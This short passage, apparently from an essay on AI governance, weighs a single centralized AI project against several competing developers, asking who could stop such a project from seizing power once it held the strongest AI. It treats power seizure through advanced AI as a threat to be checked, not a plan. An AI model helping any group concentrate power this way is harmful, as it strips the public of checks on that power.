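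Advocates of a single project would have to explain who could stop it from seizing power once it controlled the strongest AI, and why its leaders couldn't remove that check. Their opponents would have to show that other developers would stay close enough to the leader in capability, and independent enough of the leader's government, to resist such an attempt.
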